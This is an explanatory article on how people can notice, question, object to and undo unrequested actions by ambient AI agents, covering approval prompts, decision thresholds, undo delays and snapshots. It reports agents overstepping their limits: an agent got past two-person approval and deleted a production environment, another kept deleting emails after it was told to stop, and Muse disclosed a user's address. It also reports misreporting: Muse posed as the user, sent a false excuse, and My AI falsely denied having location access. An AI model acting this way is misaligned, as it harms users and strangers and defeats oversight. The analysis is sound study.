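# How people can challenge or reverse what an ambient AI system did without being asked

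## What ambient AI systems do unasked, and what it means to contest it

An ambient AI system runs continuously in the background, senses its user's circumstances and can act without a prompt. It may monitor a home through sensors, a conversation through a microphone, or an inbox or calendar through the user's accounts. Much of what it does is useful, such as turning down the heating in an empty house. When it gets something wrong, a person has to discover an action they never asked for, work out why it happened, object to it and get it corrected, often without a screen. In medicine, "ambient AI" usually refers more narrowly to software that listens to consultations and drafts notes.

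### From vanishing computers to agents that act

The idea that computers should work in the background is older than ambient AI. In *The Computer for the 21st Century* (1991), Mark Weiser argued that computers should vanish from attention as writing does when people take in a street sign without consciously reading it. His group at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center wanted to put hundreds of small networked computers in a single room. In their experimental offices, people wore clip-on badges that signalled their location to receivers. Doors opened only to the right badge, telephone calls rang wherever the recipient was, and the system filled in appointment diaries automatically. It assumed that several people in one room were having a meeting, and that the files open on the room's display were most probably its subject.

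Weiser compared ambient computers to the 22 motors and 25 solenoids in a typical car. He wrote that an attentive driver might notice each motor starting, but there would be no point. That is fair for a wiper motor, but less fair for an automated diary that has logged a meeting nobody held. Weiser wanted people to stop noticing the machines at work, but this also keeps them from noticing the machines' mistakes.

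Weiser's rooms mostly adjusted to facts such as who was standing where. *Proactive Computing* (2026) calls such systems context-aware: they sense location, activity or time and adapt behaviour that a designer fixed in advance. A proactive system also anticipates a need and starts something on its own. Consumer products have quickly become more proactive. In *ChatGPT Can Now Deliver Custom Daily Updates*, Jackson (2025) reported that OpenAI's ChatGPT Pulse worked overnight through a user's chat history and, if connected, their email and calendar, and produced a set of cards to read in the morning. A reader can quickly dismiss a bad card. A year later, Shivam's *Chatbots to always-on AI* described agents, including OpenAI's Dots and Meta's Muse, that keep working in connected applications after the user has left. Anthropic's Claude Duet, according to The Indian Express' *What is Claude Duet,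 Anthropic’s personal AI agent*, can check a user's accounts every few hours without waiting for instructions.

*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 435 works, defines an always-on agent by the preferences, credentials, permissions and open commitments it keeps from earlier sessions, any of which can shape or authorise its next action. An agent can meet this definition even if it is idle most of the day. Most ambient systems will meet it too, and the stored permissions matter a good deal for anyone trying to object to what a system did.

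### Three kinds of unrequested action

An unrequested action is one the user did not ask for at the time. Design research often calls such actions implicit or proactive. The term "unrequested action" covers three different situations.

In the purest case, the system acts on its reading of the circumstances, without any request. People seem to want some of this. Participants in the design study behind *Towards Fluent Interaction with Cyber-Physical Architecture* (2026), which concerns rooms with moving shelves, expected the room to act at times without a prompt. The same work shows how easily a room could misread them. An arm stretched towards the wall, palm outward, might mean that a moving shelf should stop, an empty one should retract, a new one should appear or a low one should rise. Even a sensible rule, such as retracting a shelf once someone lifts the last object off it, can fail when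 that person is only taking a plant to the sink to water it and will want to put it back.

Other actions start from a real request but go beyond it. A journalist asked OpenAI's Operator, an agent that controls a web browser, to find cheap eggs nearby, and it bought a dozen for about $31 on his card. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) include the case in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, their study of agent failures. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) presents a scripted day of 18 agent actions, 11 that the user's stated goals required and 7 that overreached, such as telephoning the airport when the task included no call, or reading bank activity to help with a travel budget.

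Requested and unrequested actions are not always easy to separate, since most tasks have side effects. A scoring guide in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) therefore distinguishes the requested work from the changes it necessarily causes and from expansions of scope. Failing to tell the user about an expansion counts against the agent, while telling the user and offering a way to undo it counts in the agent's favour only if the action is reversible.

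How often agents overstep also depends on what the user spelled out. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and Zhang (2026) gave coding agents harmless tasks in two versions, one of which stated in the prompt what the agent had permission to do. Across the paired scenarios, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, overstepped at a rate of 0% with that statement and 17.1% without it. The study tested programming tasks rather than household ones, but few people list what an assistant may do before asking it to buy groceries.

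The remaining kind of action rests on a standing permission, which is consent given once that covers similar later actions, such as an "always allow" setting or a recurring schedule. The user did agree to something, but possibly months ago. Ding and colleagues point out that a cached credential can keep granting access long after the user meant it to lapse. An agent can also inherit permissions from a person. In December 2025, Amazon's Kiro coding agent was assigned to fix a bug. It inherited an engineer's elevated access, got past a rule that two people must approve production changes, and deleted the environment, which took a cloud service in mainland China offline for roughly 13 hours. The deletion also went well beyond the assigned bug fix, so a single incident can belong to two kinds.

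Most documented cases appear to be actions that went beyond a request or relied on a standing permission, although this is an inference rather than a count. Wang and colleagues coded 695 incidents from two public repositories. Their largest category, with 261 incidents, was agents exceeding what the user had delegated. Another 44 incidents involved authority that had been extended beyond its original purpose. The categories overlap, and 170 of the 261 incidents arose at low autonomy, often within a single exchange. In one, an image tool lightened a student's skin when she wanted a more professional headshot. More importantly, Wang and colleagues define an agent as a system pursuing goals its user has specified, so their method would not find many actions taken without a request.

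*The Autonomous Agency Scale* (Presgraves, 2026) offers thin support for the same conclusion. Presgraves scored what six systems do while nobody is using them, and traced everything the three task agents did in idle time to schedules, mostly ones their users had set. He was the only rater, built one of the six systems, and scored the other five largely from public documentation. His strictest test, whether activity continues after someone removes every trigger, is also stricter than the definition of unasked action needed here. A thermostat agent that responds when a motion sensor detects no movement has a trigger, even though nobody asked it to act.

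Each situation gives the user a different complaint. Someone who asked for prices and got a purchase can point to what they asked for. Someone who once clicked "always allow" has to argue about what that permission covered, and the operator (the company or organisation that runs and configures the system) can cite that click in its defence. Someone who asked for nothing can dispute only what the system inferred about their life. That user is also the least likely to look for a result, because they don't expect one.

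### What contesting means when the system acts for someone

Research on contestability developed around decisions that institutions make about people, such as those on loans, welfare payments and fines. *Contestable Camera Cars* (Alfrink, Keller and colleagues, 2023) uses a broad definition from Alfrink's earlier work. Contestable AI is "open and responsive to human intervention" throughout its lifecycle, from design onwards, and it sets up a procedural relationship between the people subject to decisions and the people controlling the system. This requires more than a human somewhere in the loop, because the two sides must be able to exchange arguments about the case. The paper also separates explanations, which describe how a system reached a result, from justifications, which argue that the result was appropriate. "The calendar showed a trip" explains why a home agent thought a house was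 empty, but people usually want to argue about whether a calendar entry is good enough grounds for telling the neighbours.

*Conceptualising Contestability* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) found a narrower view of contestation. It analysed the 65 published submissions that touched on contestability after the Australian government asked for comments in 2019 on a draft AI ethics framework, which listed contestability as a principle in its own right. Most treated contestation as a process that follows the event, such as an appeal, rather than something to design into the system. The submissions came mainly from universities and companies, so they are a poor guide to public opinion, but they do show what organisations likely to run such processes had in mind.

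A workable definition of contestability for ambient AI systems is the practical ability to question an action, object to it and have the objection change the outcome or the system's later behaviour. The definition includes later behaviour because an objection can succeed in one case without changing the system. Lyons and colleagues recall Australia's automated welfare-debt scheme, in which people won individual cases before a tribunal while the system kept issuing debts to others.

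By comparison, someone fined for parking in Amsterdam gets a letter, a date, the evidence and a deadline for appeal. Alfrink and colleagues describe the process. A camera car scans a number plate and checks it against a national register. If no payment arrives within five minutes, a human inspector looks at four photographs for exceptional circumstances, such as unloading at the kerb, and can send a colleague on a scooter if in doubt. The tax authority then posts the fine to the car's owner, who has six weeks to appeal on a website that displays the photographs.

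Someone whose home agent wrongly judged that the house would be empty for the weekend and turned down the heating gets none of these by default. There is no decision letter, because nobody thinks of turning down a radiator as a decision. There may also be no identifiable moment of decision, if the system's estimate of the probability that the house was empty rose gradually over an afternoon. By the time anyone could object, the house is already cold, which can't be undone the way the authority can withdraw a demand for money.

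Two further differences get less attention. First, most ambient actions would individually fall below any plausible threshold for contestability, but they add up over a year. Submissions to the Australian consultation wanted contestability for decisions with a "significant impact" but disagreed about what that meant. Second, when a system acts for someone, other people may take the action as that person's own. A third party, meaning anyone affected who is neither the user nor the operator, often has no connection to the system. *VisionClaw* (2026), which presents an always-on agent in smart glasses, raises the concern that a passer-by who once worried that the wearer was recording them now has to wonder whether the wearer's AI is looking them up.

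### Notice, an account, a way to object, and repair

A person on the receiving end of an unrequested action needs four things.

People who want to challenge something an ambient AI system did need notice, which is anything, from any source, that tells them the action took place. In Portland, Oregon, a couple's Amazon Alexa recorded a private conversation and sent it to one of the husband's employees. The couple had no notice until the employee told them.

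To contest what an ambient AI system did, people need a true account of what it did, when, on what evidence and under which permission. *Report on The 1st Workshop on Human-Centered Proactive and Personalized Agents* (Kaur, Raju and colleagues, 2026) records that participants at the 2026 workshop repeatedly asked why now, why this, based on what data, and with what alternatives. A system's own answer may be false. For example, Snapchat's My AI told a user that it had no access to their location and then named the nearest McDonald's.

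People need a way to object that has some effect. A Meta alignment director saw an agent built on OpenClaw, an agent framework, mass-deleting her inbox and repeatedly told it to stop from her phone. It continued until she reached her computer and killed the process, by which time it had permanently deleted more than 200 emails. An objection also has to change what the system has learned, or the system will do the same thing again. Several people who tried the agent in *Deep Personalization* (2026), which learns mostly from watching its user, asked to see more of what it had learned and to have more control over its learning.

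Finally, people need reversal, which restores the state before the action. Where that is impossible, they need a compensating action, which is a new step that offsets the damage, such as a refund or a correction. Wang and colleagues describe an agent that removed another member from a waiting list while testing which actions a booking system allowed. When asked to undo this, the agent reported that it could not restore the member's place.

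Notice, account, objection and reversal each depend on the step before. People who don't know the system acted won't ask for an account of what it did. If they don't get one, their objection is likely to address the wrong problem, because they can't tell whether to dispute a faulty sensor, a wrong guess or an old permission. If the objection fails, reversal depends on the system detecting its own error. Each step also takes time, and many actions have an undo window, a period after which nobody can cancel or reverse them. If notice arrives after the window closes, reversal is no longer possible.

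Incident records understate how often users cannot see what an agent is doing or has done, because an action that nobody discovers is never reported. Wang and colleagues found only 38 such incidents.

### A family that had not left

In a hypothetical household, a home agent infers that the family has left for the weekend when they are still at home. It lowers the heating, moves Saturday's grocery delivery to Tuesday and messages the neighbour that the house is empty.

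One wrong inference has produced three effects. The heating change may fall under an "away mode" that somebody switched on last winter, but nobody ever asked for a message to the neighbour. The effects also differ in how reversible they are. The heating is almost fully reversible, since somebody can turn it back up after a chilly hour or two. The family can restore the delivery until the shop gives the slot to another customer, after which they can only book a later one or go shopping. Once the neighbour has read the message, nobody can effectively take it back. A correction helps, but the neighbour may already have told someone else, or may ignore a light in the window that would otherwise have seemed normal, or call the police about it.

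The example also shows that people can sometimes repair an effect without an explanation, as when a parent who feels cold turns the heating up without knowing why it went down. But that fixes only the effect the parent can feel, and they have no reason to suspect the other two. The family is least likely to notice the effect that is hardest to reverse.

There are four main views on how to protect a family like this. The first is that the system should ask for approval before each action that matters, which leaves less to contest afterwards. The second is that the system may act freely as long as it keeps its actions reversible and gives people enough time to reverse them. The third is that the family most needs a reliable record of what the system did and answers to any questions they have about it. The fourth is that a system should not judge complaints about itself, so people need to be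 able to appeal to someone else, whether the operator's staff, an independent body or a court applying whatever legal right to contest exists.

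## The case for asking first

On the first view, an ambient AI system should get someone's agreement before doing anything significant. A home agent that infers a family is away for the weekend should send a short question to a parent's phone and wait for an answer before it adjusts the heating, changes the grocery order or contacts the neighbour. If the family is at home, the parent answers no, and the agent has done nothing that anyone needs to contest.

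The main argument for asking first is that it leaves the person affected with less to do. After an unrequested action, that person has to discover it, get an account of it, object and have it reversed, and can fail at any of those steps. An approval prompt, which is a request for consent shown before a particular action, provides the notice and the account together, when the person can object with one word and there is nothing to reverse. Asking first also means that the agent doesn't act if the person doesn't respond. If the parent overlooks the prompt, the message is never sent, so the neighbour isn't left believing that the house is empty, as happens when the parent overlooks a report sent afterwards.

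Asking is also an easy way for the system to get information it lacks. It can only estimate from motion sensors and calendar entries whether the family has left, but anyone in the family knows. Correcting a mistake through records, undo windows and appeals takes more work than asking the one question that would have prevented it.

Another argument for asking first applies even when the system makes no mistake. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to suggest which emails she could archive or delete, and finds that it has already deleted a few. They were promotions, and she lost nothing she wanted. Zhang and colleagues still count this as a failure, because she had asked only for suggestions and kept the decision for herself. They draw on the law of agency, under which someone acting for another person should stay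 within the authority given. A refund or an undo button can repair a loss, but neither lets her make the decision that the agent made for her. People will disagree about how much that matters when the outcome is fine. Few would mind a system adjusting a radiator without asking, but many more would mind it sending a message in their name.

### When to act, when to ask and when to do nothing

Questions also interrupt the user, and an assistant that asked about everything would be useless. In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), Horvitz worked out when a question is worth the interruption. His example was LookOut, a Microsoft Research program that analysed each email as the user opened it and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. Depending on that estimate, it did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar with a draft appointment without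 asking.

Suppose first that the system can only act or do nothing. Let *p* be the probability, given the evidence, that the user wants the action. Acting has one value if the user wants the action and another if they don't, and so does doing nothing. The expected value of each option is the average of its two values, weighted by *p* and 1 − *p*, and the system should choose the option with the higher expected value. The two options are equally good at a threshold, which Horvitz calls *p\**:

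$$p^* = \frac{L}{L + B}$$

Here *B* is what the user gains from a wanted action and *L* is what they lose from an unwanted one, both compared with inaction.

Suppose a right action is worth 10, a wrong one is worth −40, and doing nothing is worth 0 (these values are illustrative, not Horvitz's). If *p* is the probability that the action is right, acting has an expected value of 10*p* − 40(1 − *p*), or 50*p* − 40, which is positive only when *p* exceeds 0.8. The threshold is this high because a wrong action does four times as much harm as a right one does good.

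Now suppose the system asks first, the user answers correctly, and the system obeys. The interruption subtracts 2 from the result, so the user gains 8 instead of 10 if they want the action and loses only 2 if they don't.

| | User wants the action | User does not want it | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ask | 8 | −2 | 10*p* − 2 |
| Act | 10 | −40 | 50*p* − 40 |

The system does best by doing nothing when *p* is below 0.2, asking when *p* is between 0.2 and 0.95, and acting when *p* is above 0.95. At 0.9, it should therefore ask, whereas under the simpler rule it would have acted.

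The upper threshold is the point at which a question stops being worth asking, because the harm it is expected to prevent, 40(1 − *p*), no longer exceeds the burden of asking, 2. If the harm from a wrong action were 400, the system should keep asking until *p* reached 0.995. If the harm were only 2, asking would never be the best choice, and the system should act whenever *p* exceeded about 0.17. An undo option reduces the harm from a wrong action and so narrows the range in which asking is worthwhile.

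The values also change with circumstances. Horvitz points out that an unwanted action is worse when the user is concentrating on other work, and that failing to help is worse when they are in a hurry. LookOut's users could adjust the utilities or set the two thresholds directly. If the user didn't answer a question, LookOut waited a while, made an apologetic gesture and disappeared.

This rule is more permissive than the strict version of asking first, since a confident enough system may act without asking. Someone who holds the strict view can reply that the table leaves out the harm of bypassing people even when the guess about what they want is right. With these values, that harm does not have to be large. Subtracting 2 from the value of acting without consent in every case makes asking at least as good as acting at every probability. The dispute between Horvitz's rule and the strict view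 is therefore partly about whether it is worse to be bypassed or to be interrupted.

A more practical difficulty is that *p* comes from the same inference that may have gone wrong, so the rule protects people when the system's estimate is uncertain but not when it is confident and wrong. A home agent that put the probability of an empty house at 0.97 would message the neighbour without asking anyone, even if the family were in the kitchen.

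### Fixed limits in dots and Muse

Commercial agents mostly avoid this difficulty with preset rules about which kinds of action need consent. OpenAI's dots, launched in September 2026, have a proactive research mode, in which a dot looks for useful updates without being asked. According to the OpenAI help page that Search Engine Journal quoted at the end of that month, a dot in this mode can read permitted sources and save private notes. Its research tools cannot directly message other people, change content through plugins or control a browser or computer. Users can write rules that loosen or tighten what a dot does on its own elsewhere, but neither those rules nor the dot can override the limits on proactive research.

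In the example of the family, a dot working unprompted could tell the parents that the calendar shows a trip, but it could not tell the neighbour, however confident it was. The drawback is that an empty house would stay heated until somebody replied.

The limit does not cover scheduled checks or assigned work, which follow other rules, and on an assignment a dot can operate its own browser. The word "directly" also leaves a gap, because notes a dot writes unprompted can influence what it does later under its ordinary permissions. At the end of September, users could not view or edit a dot's individual memories, and disconnecting an app did not erase what the dot had already saved from it. A user could therefore be asked to approve an action based on a wrong note they could not inspect.

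Meta's November 2026 guide to Muse for UK users promises that Muse will show what it is about to do and wait for approval before doing anything like sending an email or buying something. Purchases always need approval, but users can let Muse do other tasks without asking each time and choose how long that permission lasts. They can also let it read email without letting it send any. A separate security agent checks what Muse does against the permissions the user has granted.

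That check cannot help when the permission is broader than the user realised. Muse therefore protects users better against unwanted purchases than against unwanted messages, because they can give it standing permission to write to strangers but never to buy even a £3 notebook.

### Pausing when there is a choice to make

Approval prompts usually offer a yes or a no, but questions can do more. *Morae* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2025) showed this with an agent that operates websites for blind and low-vision people. Most web agents rely on the user to watch the screen and notice a poor choice in time, which someone using a screen reader often cannot do.

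Peng and colleagues began with a week-long field study in which four blind or low-vision people used an existing type of web agent for their own tasks. Of the 638 queries they collected, 576 were feasible requests for action, spread over 40 platforms. Of the tasks the agent could carry out, 19% lacked details it needed, and 13% led to several equally good options, so it picked one arbitrarily. One participant asked for the cheapest sweetened sparkling water. Several flavours had the same price but different ratings, and the agent put one in the basket without mentioning the others.

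Morae tries to pause only at points like this. At each step, the agent generates questions about what is unclear and tries to answer them from the user's request, the current page and its actions so far. If an important question is still unanswered, it stops, presents the options in a form that works with a screen reader, and waits. It also gives audio feedback on each action.

Peng and colleagues tested Morae on 256 tasks across eight types of interface. It was better at detecting when it needed to pause and completed more tasks than OpenAI's Operator and several simpler methods. In a study with ten blind and low-vision participants, people made choices that better fitted their preferences, felt more in control and completed more tasks with Morae than with Operator or a fully automated agent.

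The higher completion rate in Morae suggests that the table above underestimates the value of asking in tasks of this kind. In the table, asking can only reduce the value of a wanted action, from 10 to 8. In Morae, the user's answer also improved the action, because the user chose the flavour. However, the study had only ten participants, all of whom had just given the agent a task and were waiting for the result. A parent who gets an unexpected question about heating during a meeting is in a different position, and the study did not test how well that parent would answer.

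### A keyboard, an address and "always allow"

In late September 2026, Matt Robb, a Toronto content creator who reviews consumer technology, let Muse run his Facebook Marketplace listings as an experiment. This led to the best-known failure of an approval system so far, which began with a keyboard listed for 15 Canadian dollars.

During set-up, the seller entered his home as the pickup address. NTV's *Satış yapacaktı, yapay zeka pazarlık yapıp alıcıyı evine gönderdi* (2026) reports that when Muse asked for permission to handle Marketplace messages, he chose to allow it always rather than once. The permission covered automatic messages based on a template, and the template included the address, according to SMARTmania's *Chtěl prodat klávesnici, místo toho měl cizince u vchodu*.

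A buyer named Usman asked whether the keyboard was still available. Muse answered from Robb's account, agreed a price, sent the address and arranged a pickup for that evening. Usman believed throughout that he was writing to Robb. NDTV Profit's *Facebook Marketplace Mishap* gives the times from Robb's screenshots. Usman reached the building at about 9:15 pm. At 9:27 he received an automatic reply, "Yep I'm here!", although Robb was not available and did not know anyone was coming. Usman left at 9:38 and gave Robb a negative rating. Muse then sent him an apology in Robb's name, claiming that something had come up, and only afterwards told Robb what had happened.

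Accounts of the keyboard's price differ. Lautier, in *L'IA Muse de Meta envoie un parfait inconnu chez cet utilisateur*, reports that Muse accepted $10 without consulting Robb, while The Free Press Journal's *Meta's Muse AI Agent Acts On Its Own, Shares Seller's Address* gives the reported sale price as $15. Since Robb complained of a lowball offer, $15 is probably the listing price. The Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, *He let Meta's AI agent sell a keyboard* (2026), describes a bigger pricing error, in which Muse suggested that Robb would take $100 less than the minimum he had set for another item. Meta acknowledged that error without further comment.

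Robb at first objected that he had never approved any of this. David Singleton, an engineering executive at Meta, replied publicly that in similar reports Muse had turned out to be following direct instructions and asking for the right permissions. When Robb and Meta's staff went through the records, they found the "always allow" click. Meta concluded that Muse had not broken its privacy rules, and according to Robb it promised to explain the permission more clearly. But in its own message to Robb, Muse attributed the disclosure to misreading the combination of a pickup address and permission for automatic replies as permission to give out the address.

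Muse asked Robb for permission to send messages, and he said yes. That turned out to be enough for it to accept an offer, disclose his address, make an appointment and assure the buyer that he was home. Robb told the Associated Press he had assumed Muse would check with him before sharing the address or accepting an offer, whatever he had clicked. That was a natural assumption, because a person helping a friend sell a keyboard would not treat permission to answer enquiries as permission to invite strangers round at night.

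The click also weakened Robb's position afterwards, so advance consent, which is supposed to protect the user, mainly protected the operator. Before anyone found the click, he was a customer whose agent had acted without authority. The discovery let Meta treat the episode as a misunderstanding about settings.

Robb's later objection did not fully work either. He told Muse to stop sharing his address, then asked some friends to test whether it had. By his account, which NTV reports, Muse gave the address to five people. If that is right, Muse was still acting on the permission granted by a button after he had told it to stop.

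### A purchase that no prompt covered

Unlike Robb, who was asked too broad a question, Annica Benning, a communications professional in San Francisco, was asked the right one, but she says the purchase went through without her approval. According to a Wall Street Journal article carried by Mint, she had returned a swimsuit and wanted her agent, made by a startup called Instinct, to show her alternatives from the same shop. The agent chose a bikini and sent her a link to approve the selection. She then received an email confirming the purchase.

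Benning's explanation is that the approval link applied to credit cards, and the agent had paid with the store credit from her return. She could not cancel the order and hoped to send the bikini back. The explanation is hers rather than Instinct's, but it is plausible. She cared whether the agent bought something. If she is right, the software checked whether it was charging a card, which is usually the same thing but wasn't in this case.

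The same agent also told her that it had booked a restaurant for an evening when she had other plans, though it had access to those plans. The booking carried a no-show fee of $50 a head. Such a reservation requires no payment up front, so a check only for payments would miss it. Meta's promise to ask before every purchase is better worded because it names the effect rather than the means of payment, but a restaurant booking might still not count as a purchase.

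### How often agents go beyond their instructions

Zhang and colleagues, at Northeastern University, Carnegie Mellon University and the University of North Carolina, built a benchmark to measure how often agents exceed their instructions, which individual stories cannot show. They collected 44 documented cases and turned them into 286 tasks by varying the setting, the stakes and the pressures on the agent. Each task has an "authorisation contract" that lists the user's instruction, what counts as finishing the job, and one or more actions that would go beyond what the user authorised.

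They then ran four models, each at low and high reasoning effort, in three software frameworks for running agents, for a total of 24 configurations and 6,864 runs. The test environment did not block forbidden actions, so an agent had to use its own judgement to stay within its instructions. A language model judged each run, and a person who checked 100 runs agreed with 97% of its overstepping labels.

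Agents overstepped in 19.2% of runs, ranging from 10.5% to 26.6% across configurations. The rate was almost the same with low reasoning effort (19.3%) as with high (19.1%). Agents also did not reliably take more care when overstepping would do direct harm. In matched pairs of tasks, they overstepped in 17.9% of runs with such harm and 20.8% without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. They overstepped more often under ordinary pressures (23.5%) than in response to malicious instructions planted in their materials (17.6%).

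Zhang and colleagues' claim that a user who delegates five tasks can expect one of them to go beyond what the user authorised is too strong. They built the tasks from cases where agents had already failed and added pressures that make failure more likely, so everyday tasks should produce a lower rate. On the other hand, they counted only the forbidden actions listed in each contract, so they may have missed other ways an agent overstepped. The tasks were also short, and each began with a request, so the figure doesn't cover actions agents take when nobody has asked for anything.

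Agents overstepped in 14.0% of runs in which they asked a simulated user a question before finishing, compared with 21.6% of runs in which they did not. The association held after adjusting for model, framework, reasoning effort and type of task. Agents could ask questions at any time, and did so before finishing in 31.8% of runs, ranging from 8.3% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash to 45.6% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.

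This supports asking, though less strongly than it might appear. The agents decided for themselves when to ask, so the difference may partly reflect easier tasks or more cautious runs. Agents also overstepped in about one in seven of the runs where they asked, even though the simulated user refused every forbidden action they asked about. Some presumably asked about one thing and overstepped on another. If agents ask in only a third of runs and still overstep this often when they do, an operator cannot rely on the model to decide when consent is necessary.

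### Approving by habit

Unlike real users, the simulated user in that benchmark considered every question on its merits. Zhang and colleagues list confirmation fatigue among the things their simulation leaves out.

Horvitz's rule shows how much this could matter. The table assumed that users always refuse actions they don't want. If someone instead approves half of them out of habit, asking about an unwanted action leads to an average loss of 22, made up of 2 for the interruption and half of 40 for the mistake. The range in which asking is the best option shrinks from 0.2–0.95 to roughly 0.73–0.9. If they approve three-quarters of unwanted actions, the range disappears, because the prompts no longer prevent enough mistakes to justify the interruptions.

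So the argument depends heavily on how often people approve requests without reading them, and neither the benchmark nor the press accounts of Robb and Benning give a figure. There are reasons to expect that people often do. If nine requests in ten are fine, a person who approves all of them is usually right and learns that reading them is a waste of time. Operators also offer ways to see fewer prompts. Muse's users can set how often it checks in, and Anthropic subtitled its account of an "auto mode" for Claude Code "a safer way to skip permissions". Neither example shows how many people use these options, or whether they had already stopped reading the prompts.

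An "always allow" button makes matters worse because it turns one careless approval into a permanent one. The people who get the most prompts are also the most tempted to click it, so a system that asks too often may get less real consent than one that asks rarely.

### Narrower, shorter and fewer permissions

Defenders of asking first can accept all of this and argue that the questions in these cases were bad, and that operators can improve them. Of their three main proposals, some would have helped more than others in the cases above.

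One option is to make permissions narrower, so each covers an effect a person would recognise. Instead of permission to send Marketplace messages, Robb could have given permission to confirm that an item was available, with separate permissions for accepting offers and sharing his address. That would probably have prevented the visit. Stating limits also seems to influence agents, as it did in the Claude Code tests described earlier. But Robb's test with his friends suggests that a stated limit is not always enough, and an operator would do better to block the action in software, as OpenAI does with proactive research. Narrower permissions also mean more questions, which add to the fatigue that made "always allow" attractive.

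Another proposal is to make permissions expire. Robb could choose only between once and always, whereas Meta's November guide describes letting users decide how long a permission lasts. Expiry would help with permissions that people have forgotten, such as the family's old "away mode". It would not have helped Robb, whose trouble began within a day of handing over his listings.

The most promising proposal is to ask only before actions that are hard to reverse. This follows from Horvitz's rule that the case for asking is stronger when a mistake would do more harm. The home agent would turn down the heating without asking, but would need an answer before it gave up the delivery slot or wrote to the neighbour. It could ask once whether the family was away, since both actions rest on that guess. People might keep reading the prompts if there were fewer of them.

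This approach does require the operator to work out beforehand which effects are hard to reverse, and the type of action doesn't always make that clear. A purchase may be easy to return at one shop and final at another. Messages are even harder to sort, because most are harmless and an agent may send dozens a day. A routine reply about collecting a keyboard brought a stranger to Robb's door, and the buyer already had his address by the time Robb learned of the message.

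## The case for acting and keeping the action reversible

If an operator should ask only about actions that are hard to reverse, it can ask less often by making more actions easy to reverse. On this view, the home agent turns down the heating and moves the delivery without asking whether the family is away, then tells the parents what it has done and gives them a way to undo it.

The main complaint about approval prompts is that they give people back the work they wanted to hand over. Someone who has to confirm forty small decisions a day still has to make all forty, whenever the agent asks. If the agent instead acts and offers an undo option, the person spends no time on the decisions it gets right.

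Undo also helps when the system is wrong but too confident to ask. A parent in a cold kitchen can turn the heating back up, however confident the agent was. Undo also works for a parent who approved the change that morning without reading the question.

### Judging the result instead of the plan

*GoEX* (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) was the first paper to state this view clearly for agents built on language models. At the time, people checked the code and commands that a model proposed before running them, which is slow and unreliable because code is hard to read. The paper instead recommends "post-facto validation", in which the action runs first and a person then looks at the outcome and keeps or undoes it. It compares this to baking, where tasting the cake probably reveals more than checking the recipe. It concedes that checking the process may be better for something like an audit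 report.

The comparison works for the heating, since few parents could review a heating schedule but all of them can tell when the kitchen is cold. It doesn't work for the message to the neighbour, because sending a message changes nothing in the house that the family could notice.

Because some actions can't be undone, Patil and colleagues combined undo with damage confinement, which limits what the agent can reach. A user might accept the risk of a pizza going to the wrong address but not want the agent to access their bank account.

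The idea has since spread well beyond research. The Business Times' *Agentic AI needs an undo button* argues that recoverability should determine how much autonomy companies give their agents. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, turned much the same principle into a five-level policy. An agent may freely do anything that changes nothing outside itself. If it can restore the earlier state exactly, it acts and then notifies the user. If it can only compensate for the effects, at a known and limited cost, it asks first unless the user has approved a budget in advance. If recovery would be hard, it asks every time. It never takes an irreversible action on its own.

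The policy depends on what "restore" means, and software can take an action back in several quite different ways.

### Waiting before acting

The simplest method is a delay. The agent queues an action, notifies the user and starts a timer. The action goes ahead when the timer runs out, unless the user cancels it first. Email programs with an "undo send" button typically work this way. They hold the message for a few seconds and cannot retrieve it once it has been sent.

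When a system waits before acting, cancelling during the delay fully prevents the action's effects, even for a message, because the action hasn't happened yet. The delay works like an approval prompt, except that the action goes ahead if the user doesn't respond. For example, if a parent misses the countdown on a message telling a neighbour that the house is empty, the message is sent.

Someone who has just pressed "send" and is still looking at the screen needs only a few seconds to cancel. A person who didn't request the action would need much longer, perhaps hours. An agent can delay a non-urgent message that long, but waiting three hours to turn down the heating in an empty house wastes three hours of heating, and a delivery slot may be gone before the agent books it.

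GoEX has a stricter version for databases. It groups the agent's changes into a transaction, so they take effect together or not at all, and keeps them provisional until the user confirms or cancels them. This guarantees that the user can cancel, but other people may have to wait for that decision before they can change the same data.

### Saving a copy first

A snapshot lets the action take effect at once. Before the agent changes a file, a database or a set of preferences, the software stores a copy of the current state. To undo the change, it restores the copy. A version history stores a series of these copies, so the user can choose how far back to go. GoEX keeps such a history for files with Git, the version-control system that most programmers use.

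Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for exact restoration. Someone must have recorded the entire earlier state, whoever is undoing the action must be able to write that state back without another person's help, and nobody outside can have seen or acted on the changed version. An activity log can satisfy only the first condition.

Even a perfect snapshot has a serious drawback, because restoring it also reverts things the agent never touched. Suppose the home agent thinks the family is away and clears the weekend from the shared calendar on Friday evening. On Saturday, a daughter adds a dentist's appointment for the following week. On Sunday, a parent notices the gaps and restores Friday's copy, which brings back the weekend entries but deletes the dentist's appointment.

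Waghmare and Sufi reproduced this problem with text files. An agent edited a file, sometimes another edit followed, and the software then tried to undo the agent's edit by one of three methods. In all eight cases with a later edit, restoring the whole snapshot erased that edit. A more cautious method restored the copy only if nobody had changed the file since the agent's edit. It preserved the later edit in all eight cases but left the agent's edit in place.

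The third method was a three-way merge, which compares the file before the agent's edit, just after it, and as it is now. The software removes the changes between the first two versions, which are the agent's, and keeps the changes between the last two, which are everyone else's. This worked in the four cases where the later edit was in a different paragraph. In the four where both edits fell on the same line, the software could not separate them and left the file unchanged for a person to resolve. The four cases in each group were near-copies of one another, so they show how the methods behave but not how often they succeed.

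This damage is easy to miss. In another test, an agent created a database table, someone added a row to it, and the undo command then deleted the table along with the row. The database now matched its state before the agent acted, so a check that only compared those two states would have passed.

Snapshots can also cover an agent's memory. *ChronoMem* (2026) saves an agent's entire long-term memory each time the agent writes to it, and lets the user return to an earlier version by asking in ordinary language. A parent could use this to remove the belief that the family goes away every weekend, which would help prevent the same mistake from recurring. But because this restores the whole memory, the agent would presumably also lose anything correct it had learned since that version. ChronoMem also does not undo effects on outside services, so restoring the memory would not retract the message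 to the neighbour.

### Reversing a single change

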